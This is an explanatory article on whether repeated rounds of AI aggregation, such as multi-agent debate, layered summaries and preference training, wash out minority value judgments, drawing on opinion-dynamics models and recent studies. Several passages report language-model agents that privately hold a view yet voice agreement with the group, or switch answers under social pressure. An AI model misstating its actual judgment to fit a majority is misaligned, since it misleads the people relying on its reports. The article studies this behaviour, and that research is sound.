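# Do Repeated Rounds of Aggregation Wash Out Minority Values in AI Systems?

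## What it means for a minority value to be lost

AI systems increasingly combine many judgments into fewer, a step called aggregation. Several language models (programs that learned to write and answer questions from large amounts of text) may discuss a problem and deliver one answer. A single model may condense thousands of public comments into a page, and developers tune models to the choices of many human raters. A minority value is a value judgment that fewer than half of the contributing people or models hold. When the result of one aggregation feeds into the next, each cycle is called a round. Researchers have started to ask whether repeated rounds remove minority values that a single round would have preserved. They also ask whether the majority's view replaces those values, or the model's own leaning (the position it tends toward when it sees nobody else's opinion).

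### One dilemma, five agents

A dilemma from *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, illustrates the problem. Someone managing scarce hospital beds in a pandemic must decide whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three gets care first. Answers run from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). Suppose four models answer 6 because of the children, and a fifth answers 2 because the young adult has lived fewer years and having children should not give anyone priority.

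A vote gives the bed to the parent, four to one, and if only the winning answer is passed on, the dissenting view is lost. With averaging, the dissenter lowers the result from 6 to 5.2. But four answers of 5 and one of 6 also average 5.2, and nobody in that group favors the young adult. Anyone who sees only the average cannot tell the two groups apart.

A written summary can include the dissenter's reasons, but the writer may leave them out. "The group favored the parent because of the children" fairly describes four fifths of the group and omits the dissenter. Language models seem to represent minority opinions slightly less well when they summarize. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summary captured each person's opinion. People who believed their view differed from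 most Americans' scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Opinions that a program flagged as unusual in content also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, while randomly drawn groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. These gaps are small, and the scores come from a trained judge model that agrees only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). Still, the gaps appear after one round of summarizing, and a second round would start from summaries that already have them.

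### Where the rounds come from

A researcher turns a language model into an agent by giving it a prompt, the text it responds to, that sets out a role, a topic and perhaps a starting stance. A program then pastes each agent's replies into the other agents' next prompts, so copies of one model can play every member of a group.

Multi-agent debate works this way. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of a model answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it for an updated response. Most of their tests used three copies and two rounds. On the hospital question, the dissenter would start by reading four arguments for the parent and none for its own side, while each of the other four would read three arguments for the parent and one against.

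Rounds can also happen inside one model. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced self-refinement, in which a model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it, up to four times in the paper's tests. The revised outputs mostly did better in human and automatic evaluations. But the method gained almost nothing on math problems, because the models rarely found their own mistakes. Gains were larger when an outside source could identify wrong answers. No outside source can do that for the hospital question. If the draft is a summary with one clause about the young adult, each revision gives the model another chance to cut the clause, and only the model's own judgment can prevent that.

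Layered summaries mix the two. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents representing individual people discussed AI policy, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent wrote a new draft after each round. The agents then argued over that draft, which was already the Policy Writer's summary of what they had said.

The slowest loop involves training. In preference training, people or models compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers to predict which one the raters would choose. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

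Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that giving each answer a single score aggregates raters' views rather than just measuring them, because that score has to stand for all the raters even when they disagree. Under idealized conditions, the score ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This favors answers that most raters find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Many developers go further and replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before training, so a four-to-one split over the hospital bed gets the same label as a unanimous choice. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats. Training on their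 combined preferences produces direct answers, and stronger tuning can widen the majority's lead.

A retraining loop forms when one model's outputs become training material for the next. Du and colleagues suggested using debate results this way. A view that dropped out of the debates would then be missing from the examples the next model learns from.

### What can happen to the dissenter

Suppose that after several rounds the system's recommendation favors the parent and omits the young adult's case. People might say that the minority view was lost, which could mean several different things.

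A minority value may be lost because the dissenter has changed its answer and nobody holds the view any longer. As a working definition, a language model agent holds a view if it gives that answer when asked separately. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among 25 agents, each with a role, a firm or open disposition and an assigned stance on a contested topic. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still had a stance ended on the same side. Their scorer read stances from the text that the agents wrote for one another, so the count cannot distinguish views that agents had dropped from views they had stopped expressing. Even if a view has disappeared, the group may not have caused the change, because an agent can drift toward the model's leaning on its own. For that reason, Fadel and colleagues also ran the same agents through the same rounds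 with only their own earlier text to read, a control known as a solo reference.

Or the agent keeps the view and does not voice it. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, set up groups of 20 agents in which 16 had instructions to oppose a policy privately. In the discussion, between 64 and 94 percent of these opponents, depending on the model, made statements that were neutral or supportive. The prompts told them that they wanted to fit in, which might seem to explain everything. But with that goal and the hint that they were alone both removed, the range was still 52 to 92 percent. (The opponents were the majority here. Silence can hide a large group as well as a small one.)

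In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for unspoken dissent inside the model. An agent first answers a question alone, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then all assert a wrong city, say Rome. Nobody writes "Spain". When an agent gave in and stated the peers' answer, Ni and Zou decoded its internal activity and checked whether the unstated country was among the 100 words the model was most poised to produce. In three of four models, the country appeared there more often than an unrelated control, by 85, 24 and 22 percentage points. Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. They tested only facts, so whether a moral view leaves a similar trace is an open question.

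A dissenter's view can also be missing from the final document even if the dissenter spoke up in every round. The summary scores above concern this kind of loss. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) applies the same idea to evidence by giving agents different facts and tracking which facts a reader could still recover from the agents' outputs after discussion.

Finally, a minority view may appear in the text of a policy and still change nothing. Anthis and colleagues found that their agents agreed on prose policies almost at once, and that the simulated people behind the agents were readily satisfied with them. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. They measured influence as the overlap between the budget a person wanted and the one the group adopted. A person who wanted everything spent on one priority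 would score 10 out of 100 if the group gave it a tenth of the money, no matter how much the text praised it. People in groups can also say more without gaining influence. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members could send private messages that an AI agent paraphrased and posted alongside its own counterarguments. The junior members wrote more but felt less influential, and senior members sometimes ignored the agent's posts.

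Having no effect on the decision is the hardest of these outcomes to call a loss. Only one patient can have the bed, and letting four people outvote one does not obviously wrong anybody. But if the next round starts from the verdict alone, nobody can reopen the question on the dissenter's grounds.

### What counts as keeping a view

If several things can count as losing a view, several can count as keeping it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three standards:

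- Overton pluralism: the system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the system faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism: the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a reply to the hospital question argues for the parent and for the young adult at equal length. It covers the range of views, but a reader would guess that opinion splits evenly, when it splits four to one. Now suppose a system gives one-word answers and says "parent" in 80 runs out of 100. Its frequencies match the five agents exactly, but every reply omits a view, and most users never see the minority one. A third system might always say "parent"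 but argue the other side well on request. It is steerable, but the minority view survives only for users who already know to ask for it.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that covering the range may conflict with matching a distribution. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would fix the first reply, but they note that models struggle to do this. Their definitions also leave open who deserves protection. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree, so a view held by one person in a thousand may fall outside the range. Matching a distribution also requires someone to choose the population, and a system that copies the five agents perfectly could misrepresent a public that is evenly divided about the bed.

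*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the standards as separate claims that need separate evidence. If a model changes its answer when told to take a perspective, this shows that it responds to the instruction, but not that it represents the perspective faithfully.

### When agreement is a gain

Du and colleagues counted convergence as success, which was right for their tasks. Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67 to 82 percent, compared with 69 percent for a majority vote among the agents. In some cases, the group found the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one. Convergence can be judged a success here because an answer key shows that the group loses an error when an agent drops a wrong total.

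The hospital question has no answer key. The stance variance of the five answers (the average squared distance from their mean) starts at 2.56 and would fall to zero if everyone ended at either 6 or 2. Both outcomes are called homogenization, and the variance does not measure whether the group is better off. Real questions often mix facts and values, though. If the dissenter had answered 2 because it misread the parent's chances of survival, correcting it would be an ordinary gain.

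Discussions of value questions can be scored on meta-consensus instead of correctness. Meta-consensus is a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the options, which opponents can reach without agreeing on the choice. The five agents would have it if both sides saw that they were disputing whether dependents should count. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, takes the measure from research on citizens' assemblies. It compares, for each pair of participants, how similar their views of the considerations are with how similarly they rank the options. Flechtner also found that groups of five AI agents began with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, so their final agreement may reflect how little they differed at the start.

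Another reason not to grade a value discussion by its endpoint is that the endpoint doesn't show why the dissenter moved. If the dissenter moves from 2 to 6, it may have met an argument it had not considered, such as that three children would lose their carer, or it may have followed the majority because four others said 6. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others as a source of evidence, from normative influence, where they want to avoid conflict or gain acceptance.

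*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates conformity from persuasion using a deliberately trivial vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that others preferred the other. Four of six models switched more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was anonymous. The case for either fruit was the same in both conditions, so persuasion cannot account for the extra switching. It is less clear how far this extends to weightier values, since the models' preference for a fruit came only from a line in the prompt.

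Asking an agent in private helps only up to a point, because its private answer can also shift to the majority's without anyone having persuaded it by argument. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) put each question to an agent twice per round, once for the group and once in a separate query that promised nobody would see the answer. When an agent that had privately disagreed went along with the group in public, they checked whether its private answer had changed too. Sometimes it had, even in discussions that limited each turn to a recommendation and at most one clue, with no free argument.

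## Models in which agents average their opinions

In the simplest mathematical models of group opinion, each agent holds a number and, in every round, replaces it with an average of its own and other agents' numbers. Repeated averaging can therefore move an agent with a minority value toward the majority even when nobody offers it a reason. These formulas are decades older than language models, and researchers have recently tested whether groups of language models follow them.

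### Plain averaging

*Reaching a Consensus* (DeGroot, 1974) describes how people who start with different estimates could arrive at a shared one. The rule is x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) lists everyone's opinions in round t and W is a table of weights. Row i holds the weights that agent i gives to each member of the group, including itself, and they add up to 1. Because the weights never change, the starting opinions and the weights are enough to compute the opinions in every later round (Wolitzky, 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*).

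In the earlier example of five agents allocating a hospital bed, let 0 stand for giving it to the parent and 1 for giving it to the young adult. Four agents start at 0 and one at 1. If each gives equal weight to all five opinions, they all hold 0.2 after one round, and further rounds change nothing. The dissenter has had some effect, since the group would otherwise be at 0, but no agent still holds a view close to the dissenter's original one. If each opinion is then converted to a yes or no with a cut-off at 0.5, all five agents choose the parent. A vote before the averaging would have recorded the dissent, with a result of four to one.

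In that example, all of the loss happens in the first round. Repetition matters more when agents change their opinions slowly. Suppose each agent gives half its weight to its current opinion and half to the group's average. After one round the dissenter is at 0.6 and the others are at 0.1, so a vote would still be four to one. After two rounds the dissenter is at 0.4, and the vote would be unanimous.

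Plain averaging leads to consensus if influence can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and the group does not cycle. Two agents who each adopt the other's opinion, for example, will swap opinions forever. When the first condition holds, the group will not cycle if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

The agents' opinions converge to a weighted mean of their starting opinions, where each agent's weight is its influence score. The scores add up to 1, and each agent's score is the sum of the weights it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent giving it. In symbols, πW = π, where π is the row vector of scores and W is the matrix of weights that agents give to one another's opinions and their own. If x(t) is the vector of opinions in round t, then πx(t+1) = πWx(t) = πx(t), so the influence-weighted mean is the same in every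 round. Once all agents hold the same opinion, that opinion must equal this mean.

Averaging has no built-in preference for the majority. With equal weights the majority dominates because it has more members, but one agent that barely changes its opinion can outweigh four that change theirs easily. If the dissenter keeps 90 percent of its weight for itself and splits the rest among the other four, who still weight all five equally, its influence score is two thirds. The group then converges to 0.67, on the dissenter's side of the cut-off.

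The gap between the stubborn dissenter and the others shrinks by 30 percent per round, so it takes seven rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size. In general, the speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W in absolute value, which is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of disagreement is multiplied each round. Two equal camps whose members give 95 percent of their weight to their own side have a factor of 0.9, so they keep about 35 percent of the original gap after ten rounds. Under this rule, a minority whose members give most of their weight to each other keeps its distinct opinion longer but still loses it eventually.

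### Anchoring to the first opinion

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a variant in 1990 in which agents give some weight to their initial opinions in every round. Their rule is x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ)x(0), where γ, the agent's susceptibility, is the share of weight that goes to the group's current opinions. The rest goes to the agent's initial opinion.

With γ at one half and equal weights in W, the dissenter moves to 0.6 and the others move to 0.1, and they all stay there. The stance variance falls to a quarter of its initial value, from 0.16 to 0.04, and a vote still comes out four to one. The first round gives the same result as the slow version of plain averaging, and only the later rounds differ.

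| Round | Half weight on own latest opinion: dissenter / others | Half weight on own first opinion: dissenter / others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 / 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.10 |

Whether later rounds weaken the minority's position thus depends on which opinion the agent holds on to. The weight it gives that opinion also matters. In this group, the dissenter settles at 1 − 0.8γ, and the group keeps (1 − γ)² of its variance. The dissenter stays above the cut-off only if it keeps more than 37.5 percent of its weight on its first opinion. With 10 percent, it ends at 0.28, and the group keeps 1 percent of its variance.

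Anchoring also limits the damage from small errors that repeat. Suppose every message understates its writer's opinion by 0.02. A group that fully averages the messages drifts down by 0.02 a round, or 0.2 after ten rounds. A group that gives half the weight to its members' first opinions drifts down by only 0.02 in total. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found this difference when agents with numerical beliefs communicated through language models. The language models distorted the beliefs in different ways. Llama, for example, shifted them all downward, while the GPT models exaggerated them in both directions. Without anchors, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchored groups using the same language models stayed much closer to where they should have ended.

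### Ignoring distant opinions

Both of the previous rules count every opinion, no matter how far it is from the agent's own. *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) examines groups in which each agent averages only the opinions within a fixed distance of its own, called the confidence bound. Deffuant and colleagues had proposed a pairwise version in 2000, in which two agents meet at random and move toward each other only if their opinions are close enough. In Goethe University Frankfurt's interactive simulation, *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence*, such pairs move to the midpoint between their opinions.

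In one example, five agents start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, and each averages only the opinions within a bound of 0.3 of its own. The three low agents settle at 0.1 and the two high agents at 0.95. These clusters are too far apart to interact, so they stay there. Plain averaging with equal weights would have put everyone at 0.44, so the bound preserves the minority of two almost unchanged. With the same bound, a single agent at 1 and four others at 0 would not move at all.

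Agents in the middle don't always bring the camps together. Adding two, at 0.38 and 0.62, puts every neighboring pair in the line within 0.3 of each other, so influence could in principle pass from one end to the other. But in the first round the low camp draws the agent at 0.38 down to 0.325, and the agent at 0.62 moves up to 0.633. The gap between them is now 0.308, just over the bound, so influence can no longer pass between the camps. Two rounds later the group has settled into four agents at 0.19 and three at 0.81.

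The outcome changes when each middle position has two agents instead of one. The four intermediate agents keep one another from moving far until the outer agents come within averaging range, and after six rounds all nine agents hold 0.44. With a cut-off of 0.5 between low and high, the high minority has disappeared. Under this rule, moderates can therefore remove a minority value, and whether they do may depend on one or two agents.

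### Whether a dissenter ought to keep averaging

The philosopher Keith Lehrer argued in 1976 that rational people should average their opinions repeatedly, as these models describe, and he developed the argument further with Carl Wagner. On Lehrer's reasoning, if you think another person is at least somewhat reliable, you should give their opinion some weight, and refusing to move at all amounts to giving it none. After one round of averaging you may still disagree, but you have learned nothing new about how reliable anyone is, so you should average again with the same weights. A University of Washington lecture quotes Lehrer as calling the alternative "individual dogmatism at some stage". If everyone keeps averaging, the group reaches consensus by DeGroot's theorem.

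A second round of averaging may not be justified even on questions of fact. When the dissenter moves from 1 to 0.6, it has already taken the other four opinions into account. The others' new position of 0.1 is a mixture of those same four opinions and the dissenter's own. If nobody has learned anything new, it is hard to see why the dissenter should move again. Perhaps it gave the others too little weight in the first round, but that would justify a single correction, not repeated averaging. People who have run out of arguments could also leave the question open until somebody finds new information.

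A further objection applies to value questions. Lehrer's weights express how reliable others are "as indicators of truth". An agent might rightly defer to a doctor on the parent's chances of survival, but it is much less clear what the doctor would be reliable about when the dispute is whether having children should give a patient priority. Without an answer to that, a dissenter who stays at 1 is not ignoring evidence, and the charge of dogmatism is much weaker. One could reply that some people are better moral judges than others, because they reason more carefully or know more about the lives at stake, but the group would still need a way to identify them, and a headcount does not provide one.

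*Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2013) argues that the Lehrer–Wagner model has serious shortcomings for factual disagreements but does much better for disagreements about preferences and ethical or aesthetic values, which it considers valid to settle by convergence through mutual respect. This view has some merit, because an average of factual opinions can be further from the truth than the best-informed opinion in the group, while the weights people give each other's values can express a willingness to compromise.

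That supports averaging as a fair compromise, which is a weaker claim than Lehrer's. A dissenter can accept 0.2 as the group's position and still think that the answer is 1. It would then report 1 again if somebody asked in the next round, and plain averaging has no place for that. (Nor can the group divide one hospital bed, although it could draw lots and give the young adult a one-in-five chance.)

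### Whether language models stay within the range

An average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it. Under plain averaging, anchoring or bounded confidence, no agent's opinion can therefore leave the range of the starting opinions, which makes the formulas easy to test.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a language model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy gave probabilities for its top five candidates, read one other copy's answer and revised its own, for five rounds. They ran each of ten cases three times with each of three language models, giving 90 discussions. In one case, Llama 3.1's probability for the correct answer, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any copy's starting probability. At least one copy overshot the range of starting probabilities by more than 0.10 in 77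 percent of Llama's discussions, compared with 23 percent for Qwen3 and 27 percent for gpt-oss. The difference between models depends on the cut-off, since all three overshot by more than 0.02 in about three quarters of discussions.

Pokharel and Dantu explain the overshoot by adding a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbor writes. They estimated each anchor from some discussions and used it to predict the round-to-round changes in other discussions. For Llama, the anchor explained 44 percent of the variation in those changes, while the ordinary formulas explained about 5 percent. Adding the anchor did not improve predictions on average for Qwen3, and it made them much worse for gpt-oss. The evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one language model and one medical task. The anchors did not generally pull agents toward the truth, since Llama settled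 on the correct disease less often than the other two models.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single exchanges rather than whole discussions. Each prompt showed an agent a probability it had supposedly already given for a claim, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, followed by a peer's probability. Dhayalkar then recorded the agent's new probability. Across 73,080 measurements with eight small language models, between 22 and 68 percent of the updates, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the two probabilities. Many of these may have had nothing to do with the peer, since the agents' answers also drifted when they saw no peer. Counting only the updates that left the range against the direction of this drift lowers the figures to between 4 and 38 percent.

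Some agents also moved away from the peer's opinion, in 5 to 24 percent of the exchanges where the two opinions clearly differed. Averaging with positive weights cannot produce this, even with a confidence bound, which only changes which opinions are averaged. Fadel and colleagues point to later formulas that include repulsion, which would be a better starting point for such cases.

Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. In some groups, up to 10 percent of the agents held a fixed probability of 0.95. If the other agents simply averaged opinions, these fixed agents would eventually bring everyone they could reach to their side. In the simulations, they shifted the final average by at most 0.15, but they often prevented agreement. For Llama, the share of groups that reached consensus fell from 100 percent to zero. A stubborn minority of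 language models may therefore prevent agreement without winning many others over, at least among models with up to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading systems.

### The pull of the model's own leaning

Averaging formulas also leave out the model's own leaning. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding it. They ran discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The agents wrote posts, and a program scored each post from −1 to 1 by comparing it with one text in favor and one against. The researchers fitted eight formulas to some of the discussions and used them to predict the others.

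Adding a constant pull toward one opinion that all agents shared improved the fit most, cutting the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88 percent. Anchoring agents to their first opinions or giving extra weight to like-minded neighbors barely improved it. In several cases, a formula with no social influence predicted best.

In the model fitted to Llama on gun control, each agent gave 67 percent of its weight to its own latest opinion, 29 percent to a shared position of 0.85, 4 percent to its first opinion and less than 1 percent to its neighbors. By this formula, a dissenting agent that begins at −1 in a group with a starting average of 0 would settle at about 0.64. It would switch sides on the issue with almost no influence from its neighbors.

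This is an extreme case, and Gemma's agents gave their neighbors far more weight on the same topic. Probine and colleagues also warn that the shared pull may partly come from the wording of the prompts or the way the program scores posts. A program that scored every post a little too favorably would produce a similar pull.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) offers a more direct check for the same pull, which is to start a group several times with different average opinions and compare where it ends. If the agents are averaging, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher. If the model's leaning determines the outcome, the group ends in the same place wherever it started. Yang adds to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule a pull of weight η toward the leaning p. With weights that preserve the group's average, the final average is (1 − κ)m + κp, where m is the starting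 average and κ = η/(1 − γ).

Because of the division by 1 − γ, the leaning has more influence when agents give more weight to the group. Suppose the leaning has a weight of 5 percent. If agents give half their weight to the group, the leaning determines 10 percent of the final average. If they give 90 percent to the group, it determines half. Those agents give little weight to their starting opinions, so even a weak leaning can accumulate over the rounds.

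On a scale from 0 to 100, Yang's groups ended within 1.5 points of their starting average on remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 moved down by about 46 points, DeepSeek's groups by 18, and Gemini's hardly at all. Yang concludes that the pull occurs mostly on settled facts, and that groups average faithfully on debatable questions.

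That conflicts with the strong pull that Probine and colleagues found on gun control. The two studies used different language models, and Yang's agents exchanged numbers in these tests while Probine's exchanged posts. An agent that sees only numbers can do little except arithmetic, so Yang's result may overstate how closely groups average when they argue in prose. Probine's result depends on an automatic score of the agents' posts. A test like Yang's that used written value disputes and measured stances with a separate questionnaire would help resolve the conflict.

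### Which opinion the agents hold on to

Whether minority values survive depends on whether agents hold on to their first opinion or their latest one, and most of the evidence suggests that language model agents hold on to their latest. Yang predicted each agent's new opinion from its first opinion, its previous one and its neighbors' average. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the models that moved noticeably, the weight on the first opinion was at most 0.08, and the previous opinion dominated. The other models moved too little for Yang to separate the effects of the first and previous opinions. Probine and colleagues never found a weight above 0.04 on the first opinion, even though their prompts reminded each agent of it.

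He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, where they describe their agents as largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. They had five copies of a language model discuss a fictional person named Noah for 20 rounds and kept each copy's first message in its prompt. But the fitted susceptibilities ran from 0.82 to 0.98, which leaves only 2 to 18 percent of the weight for the first opinion. In the hospital group, that little weight would preserve at most about 3 percent of the variance.

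*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) is the exception. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and a six-item questionnaire measured their opinions after each round. Among the formulas compared, Friedkin–Johnsen fitted best for three of six language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A shared drift fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash best, a pull toward the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best, and no formula was clearly best for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had a fixed one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, and this may have anchored its opinions. The result was not very stable, since a shared drift fitted GPT-4.1 best in three of five runs with 20 agents and 40 rounds.

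A good fit also does not prove that agents influenced one another. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which only other agents' influence can bring opinions together, fitted all five discussions best. But Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran a control in which agents answered the questionnaire each round without writing or reading any statements. The standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in this control, and to 0.16 with discussion. When the researchers gave the agents strongly committed personas, every agent stayed on its assigned side when alone. After discussion, only 60 percent of Claude Opus 5's agents were still on their assigned side, and 20 percent had crossed the midpoint to the other side.

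Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, directly compared the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a language model. They took 50 starting positions from Reddit comments and assigned them either to agents that followed the rule exactly or to agents run by Microsoft's Phi-4. Each agent read the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own starting position. On gun control, the final variance was 0.62 with only rule-following agents and 0.26 with only Phi-4 agents. On abortion, it was 0.58 and 0.35. The size of these gaps depends partly on the researchers' choice to have rule-following agents keep between 23 and 41 percent of their weight on their starting positions. Still, the Phi-4 agents moved further from where they started, even though every prompt included their own opening statements.

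First opinions may count for so little because a language model agent usually has only its prompt to go on, whereas a person remembers having held a view. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) tested agents that judged gender stereotypes in occupations over ten steps, and its data suggest that the agents' influence on one another depends only on the current prompt. If the program stops including an agent's first opinion in the prompt, the agent has no record of it to return to. Including it is easy, but the agent may still give it very little weight, as the agents of Probine and colleagues did.

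Bounded confidence could protect a minority even without such an anchor, but few language models seem to behave that way. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents choose which peers to take seriously, GPT-4.1 agents clearly preferred peers with similar opinions, and the group's opinions stayed more spread out (0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent read all the others). Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same preference, Gemini 3.7 Flash showed it more weakly, and the other three models showed almost none.

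### One neighbor and many

All the averaging formulas calculate a group's influence from the influence of its individual members. To test this, Yang showed an agent one neighbor's opinion, varied that opinion, and measured how far the agent's answer moved for each point of change, a quantity called the coupling gain. A gain of 0 means that the agent ignores the neighbor, and a gain of 1 means that it copies the neighbor completely. The gains were 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude. They were about the same when the number wasn't attributed to anyone, so the gain measures a response to any number in the prompt, not specifically to a peer's opinion.

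When Yang had six agents argue in free text, DeepSeek's groups stayed far apart, even though these gains suggest they would converge most easily. Opinions ended 59 to 76 points apart on average for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but only 3 to 5 points apart for Claude and GPT-5.5. How far an agent moved when it read written arguments from a whole group predicted convergence. This group pull was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5 and close to zero for the other three. Across 16 language models, those with a stronger group pull tended to have a smaller final spread of opinions (a correlation of −0.70).

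Part of this reversal comes from the switch from numbers to prose, since DeepSeek's response to a single neighbor also fell, to 0.27, when the neighbor wrote an argument. But 0.27 is still far from zero, and an agent that averages cannot respond clearly to one neighbor and hardly at all to several who agree. Across 15 models, those that responded more strongly to a single neighbor tended to be pulled less by a group, although this trend could be chance (p = 0.07). If the trend is real, whether a dissenter keeps its opinion depends on how its language model reacts to agreement among others, which no test with a single neighbor can measure.

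## Models of majority-following and chance loss

When agents exchange exact opinions and average them, the same starting group always reaches the same result. Groups of language models are less predictable because an agent usually passes on a single answer and picks its words partly at random. The same prompt can produce "the parent" in one run and "the young adult" in the next. A minority view can therefore disappear by chance, even if no agent favors the majority. Before attributing a loss to majority-following, it helps to know how often chance alone would cause one.

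### An expected belief that never changes

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, in their model of multi-agent debate, a round of debate leaves, on average, an agent's belief in the right answer unchanged. This looks reassuring for minorities because the proof does not depend on the answer being right, so the result applies equally to a minority value.

Each agent in the model holds points for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the points. An agent with one point for the young adult and four for the parent says "young adult" one time in five. (Formally, the points are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities before using them to draw an answer.) In each round, every agent reads its neighbors' latest answers and its own, and adds one point to an answer for each time it appears.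 The proof also assumes that the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition because they start with the same points and add the same points.

Let p be the share of an agent's points that favor the young adult, S its total points and n the number of answers it reads. Each answer favors the young adult with an average probability of p, so the agent adds np points to that side on average. Its expected new share is (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

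The five agents in the hospital bed example do not meet the condition. The dissenter is certain of an answer that the group on average believes only to degree 0.2, so the dissenter's expected belief in it falls. But Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if all agents have the same number of points and all read one another. If each agent starts with five points, the first round gives the same result as the slow version of plain averaging, and the average stays at 0.2.

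To test the theory, Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small language model on seven sets of questions. The table gives Qwen2.5's average accuracy, in percent, alone and in the first and fifth rounds of debate.

| Task | Alone | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81 | 54 | 49 |
| School math problems | 87 | 77 | 73 |
| Professional medicine | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Formal logic | 49 | 49 | 40 |
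| Sentence completion | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Common sense | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 48 | 46 | 46 |

Choi and colleagues describe accuracy as essentially flat over the five rounds. That fits four of the tasks well, but accuracy in formal logic fell by nine points. The arithmetic scores are also a problem for the theory. Most of their fall seems to have happened in round 1, when agents first read one another's answers.

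The last task is the closest to a value question, because the answer counted as correct is whichever reply a human rater preferred. Accuracy barely changed on this task, but the agents had started no better than chance.

A flat average is also weak evidence about what happens inside each group. If four of five agents are right on half the questions and only one is right on the other half, average accuracy is 50 percent. If every group then adopts its majority's answer, half the groups are entirely right and half are entirely wrong, so average accuracy is still 50 percent even though no minorities remain. The flat rows in the table could therefore result from chance alone, strong majority-following, or agents that ignore one another.

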